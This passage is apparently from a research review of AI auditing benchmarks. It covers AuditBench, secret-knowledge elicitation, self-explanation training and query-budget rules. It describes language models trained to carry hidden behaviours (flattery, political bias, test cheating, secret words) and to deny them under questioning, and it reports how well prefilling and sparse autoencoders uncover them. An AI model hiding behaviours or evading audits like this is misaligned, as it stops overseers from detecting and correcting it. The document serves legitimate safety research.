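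Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with words that people had marked as evidence. Asking a model to name the main reasons for its answer before editing made its edits smaller and closer to the human choices. But the edits changed the model's answer less often, so the explanations described its behaviour less accurately even though they looked better to a human reader.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to do this better. They replaced each word of an input in turn with a "redacted" marker and found the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. They then trained the model to give explanations based on that word in one of three styles: naming it, rewriting the text with it redacted, or changing it so that the answer flips. The table shows how often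 the explanations led to a different answer for their larger model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Task | Naming, before → after | Redacting, before → after | Rewriting, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Topic of news articles | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

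Training helped in seven of the nine cases. The improvement also carried over between explanation styles, so a model trained only to name influential words became better at rewriting sentences to flip its answer.

An explanation could name the most influential word and still fail the judge's test, because the remaining words were often enough to support the same answer. When Doi and colleagues redacted the most influential word in 1,000 of the training tweets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer only 30.4% of the time. The low figures for naming a word therefore don't mean that most of the explanations were wrong.

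Doi and colleagues built the explainer's training examples with the same kind of redaction that the judge uses to score the naming and redacting styles, so the explainer got some of the judge's evidence during training. At test time, however, the model has to explain its answer without testing the explanation. If it could run its own edits, it could keep rewriting a sentence until its answer changed. The success rate would then be a poor measure of the model's self-knowledge, but the user would get an altered input that does change the answer.

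## Whether results from fixed inputs carry over to open audits

A white-box method that helps when everyone has the same ten cars may add nothing when an auditor can ask about any car. On the fuel-economy model, a hybrid search finds a relevant field in at most four queries, so a gradient score that identifies the same field adds little. But the search works only because the auditor has a complete list of fields. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a chatbot has no such list and doesn't know what to ask, so unlimited queries don't help much.

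### An audit with few limits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on chatbots with hidden faults of this sort. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

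Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers taught a model the behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to admit the behaviour by showing it evasive replies, either alone or combined with penalties for confessing. Before this step, models confessed in about 9% of tests when taught with conversations and 51% when taught with documents. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, with penalties, these rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

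The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can send the target any number of messages, with any content, in conversations of any length, but it has to stop investigating once it has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. Each of the 56 models is audited 16 times, so every overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

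Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all of the target's responses. Petri, a separate auditing program, holds its own conversations with the target and gives the agent the transcripts.

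The white-box tools include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the target model towards honesty or confession.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Who writes the prompts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | The agent | 34.5–35.0% |
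| Petri | Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | The agent | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had no penalty for confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the penalty, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any group.

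Those two tools also gave no reliable benefit in *Pando*, so the negative result holds under both designs. AuditBench includes neither RelP nor ordinary gradient attribution, so it does not test the positive result from *Pando*.

Zhong and colleagues object that unlimited black-box queries leave AuditBench open to the elicitation confounder. Their objection fits the results for the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of those audits, with or without the penalty for confessing, which leaves little for another tool to find. The method's success may also depend on how the researchers made the models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce something like them when it continues raw text, but if a fault arose in ordinary training, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

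The objection can't explain the results for models that learned from conversations and had the penalty. The average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, so black-box questioning still missed a lot. Even so, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Fifty prompts against hundreds of conversations

*Pando* also objects that AuditBench gave Petri, a black-box baseline, a high budget, while the sparse autoencoder results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues' figures support the factual part of this objection. Petri ran 106 scenarios three times on each target, for about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns, which could amount to 4,770 replies. It then forwarded the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. The autoencoder tool used the same 50 general prompts for every model, and the agent couldn't request readings on other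 prompts.

However, Petri was one of the tools under test, and it did worse than the baseline of ordinary chat, so its large budget didn't make the autoencoders look bad. Most of its standard scenarios concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. The results varied greatly between behaviours. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri and 17 without it. It detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 audits with Petri and 60 without it.

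The complaint applies better to the scaffolded tools, which had the highest scores. The 25,000-token limit covers only what the agent writes, not what its tools return. A short request to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies, whereas an agent without one has to write every prompt itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the scaffolded tools scored higher because the helper model wrote better prompts or because it wrote more of them.

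The agent could chat freely when it had the autoencoder readings, so it wasn't limited to 50 prompts in the way that *Pando*'s methods are limited to ten inputs. It could follow up a reading with a question, but it couldn't see the activations that the question produced. This matters for behaviours that appear only in certain situations. None of the white-box tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, perhaps because general prompts don't trigger it.

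Fixed prompts can't fully explain the weak white-box results. The agent could apply steering to any message it chose, yet steering towards honesty gave the lowest overall score in the table. Steering towards confession was one of the two best white-box tools, but it did worse than the scaffolded tools.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent. They collected each tool's outputs on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model to guess the behaviour from the outputs alone. In another version, a model that knew the right answer judged whether individual outputs contained strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to improve the agent's audits, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

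Part of the gap arises because agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the target about a third as often as without Petri, and in half of those audits they used the questions to test ideas taken from the summaries.

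An agent can also see good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One of the behaviours is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder readings for a model with this behaviour mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

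This is direct evidence against assuming that results from fixed inputs carry over. *Pando* resembles the tests without the agent, since GPT-5.1 reads a tool's output once and writes a rule, without having to decide when to use the tool, which readings to follow up or when to stop. A method could do well in *Pando* and still fail to help an auditor who has to make those decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggest that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable.

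### Models with a secret

The choice of inputs can also make a white-box tool look worse than it is. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information while denying they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that represents data as ordinary characters. The third gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender.

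A small language model acts as the auditor and receives a single exchange with the target. In one test, the exchange is a direct question about the secret, which the target usually refuses to answer. A white-box tool also gives the auditor readings from the target's activations, while a black-box tool gives it the target's response to a new input, such as one where the reply already begins "My secret is:".

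Making the target continue its own reply or the user's message revealed the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also did better than the exchange alone for these two secrets, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method revealed the secret word, although combining these methods with asking for it in another language improved the results.

The black-box methods had an advantage because they put new text into the target, while the white-box readings came from the original exchange. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations often contain no trace of the secret. In another test, which used ordinary questions whose answers depended on the secret, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses considerably in most cases. An auditor who could choose the inputs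 could take readings on questions like these and avoid those the model refuses.

So the logit lens helped here but not in *Pando*. This is probably because the model has to represent a secret word or a user's gender, whereas the task in *Pando* is to find which of ten represented fields the model uses. Even two tests with fixed inputs can give different results for the same tool when they hide different kinds of information.

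Training details also affect how well the tools work. In an earlier version of the study, white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models because the small training set had left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations. The researchers corrected this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training set.

It is doubtful that the white-box gains would hold in an open audit. Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person or a capable language model might uncover the secrets through a longer conversation, and that this makes it hard to show a clear need for special tools.

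### A ban, a cap or no limit

A benchmark can forbid new inputs, allow a fixed number of them, or allow as many as the investigator wants, and it measures something different under each rule.

| Rule | What a score measures | What can distort the comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new inputs | How much a method learns from given evidence | The designers' choice of inputs, and gaps that one query could fill | *Pando* |
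| A capped number of chosen inputs | How much an investigator learns from that many queries | Skill at choosing inputs, and what counts as a query | Adversarial Vision Challenge |
| No limit | What an investigator and a tool find together | The number of queries each tool makes, and how well the investigator uses it | AuditBench |

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was a 2018 contest in which programs made small changes to pictures to fool image classifiers. The rules on AIcrowd, the host platform, let each program run the classifier on up to 1,000 inputs of its own design per picture. The contest was meant to find good attacks, so it measured how well programs chose inputs, a skill that *Pando* is designed to exclude.

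The contest also made its queries comparable by requiring every classifier to return the same answer each time it was given the same picture, regardless of which pictures came before. A program had 900 seconds for ten pictures. If it used all its queries and the classifier took the maximum 40 milliseconds for each, the classifier would take up 400 seconds, leaving 500 for the program's own calculations.

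Queries to a chatbot are harder to count. A Petri conversation could count as one query or 15, and one call to a scaffolded tool could count as one query or 100. A cap on calls would favour scaffolded tools, while a cap on replies would remove much of their advantage. The designers would also have to decide whether a gradient calculation counts as a query.

*Pando*'s inputs are short and its answers are yes or no, so a cap would be easier to define there. A cap would also allow adaptive querying, in which the investigator chooses each input based on earlier answers. A white-box tool could then be useful by reducing the number of queries needed. With a four-field rule, changing every field once for a car in each of the 16 branches takes 160 queries. If a tool reliably identified the four fields, the investigator would need to change only those, which takes 64 queries.

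RelP isn't that reliable yet. For four-field rules in models without explanation training, Zhong and colleagues found that 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 named with RelP's help were correct, but it named only 46% of the fields the rules used. With the ten answers alone, these figures were 50% and 28%. An investigator who changed only the fields named with RelP's help would miss more than half of the relevant fields. It would be safer to use the scores to decide which fields to test first, though this would save fewer queries.

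A benchmark could measure what the tool adds by giving the same investigator the same cap on queries with and without it. The tool might help the investigator choose better inputs, and this should count because it is a real benefit in an audit. The measured benefit could still depend on the size of the cap. RelP's lead in *Pando* shrank with more random inputs, and carefully chosen ones would probably shrink it faster. In Liu and Yang's audits, which did not limit queries, access to a network's weights added almost nothing.

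### Knowing what to ask

A white-box tool can still be useful in an open audit if it suggests a question the auditor wouldn't have thought of. One behaviour in AuditBench is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to specific laws. For the version trained on documents without the penalty for confessing, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits using chat alone. With autoencoder readings that mentioned regulation and AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and also in 15 with scaffolded text completion, so a large and varied set of prompts did at least as well without access to the model's internals.

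Reading a model's internals has a clearer advantage when the auditor can't run the input that matters. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this with 270 small networks that classify strings of brackets. A network could classify all the training data correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which never appeared in training.

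The researchers looked at how each network distributed its attention on familiar strings. Some networks had components that tracked where the nesting went wrong, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings too. Predicting how a network would handle unfamiliar strings therefore required only familiar ones, so the prediction could have been made under a fixed-input rule.

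An auditor who could write new strings would hardly need this analysis. A network that counts brackets accepts ")(", while one that checks nesting rejects it. A few networks check only whether the first bracket is an opening one. They also reject ")(", but they accept "())(", which a network that checks nesting rejects. Two queries are therefore enough to distinguish the three rules, if the network follows one of them consistently.

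An auditor who couldn't write those strings would find the attention pattern valuable but would need to interpret it carefully. When Li and colleagues disabled the components, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted it. The pattern is therefore a sign of the rule but not necessarily part of how the network carries it out. The researchers knew the sign was reliable only because they had run many similar networks on the unfamiliar strings. An auditor with one new model and a fixed set of inputs couldn't do that.
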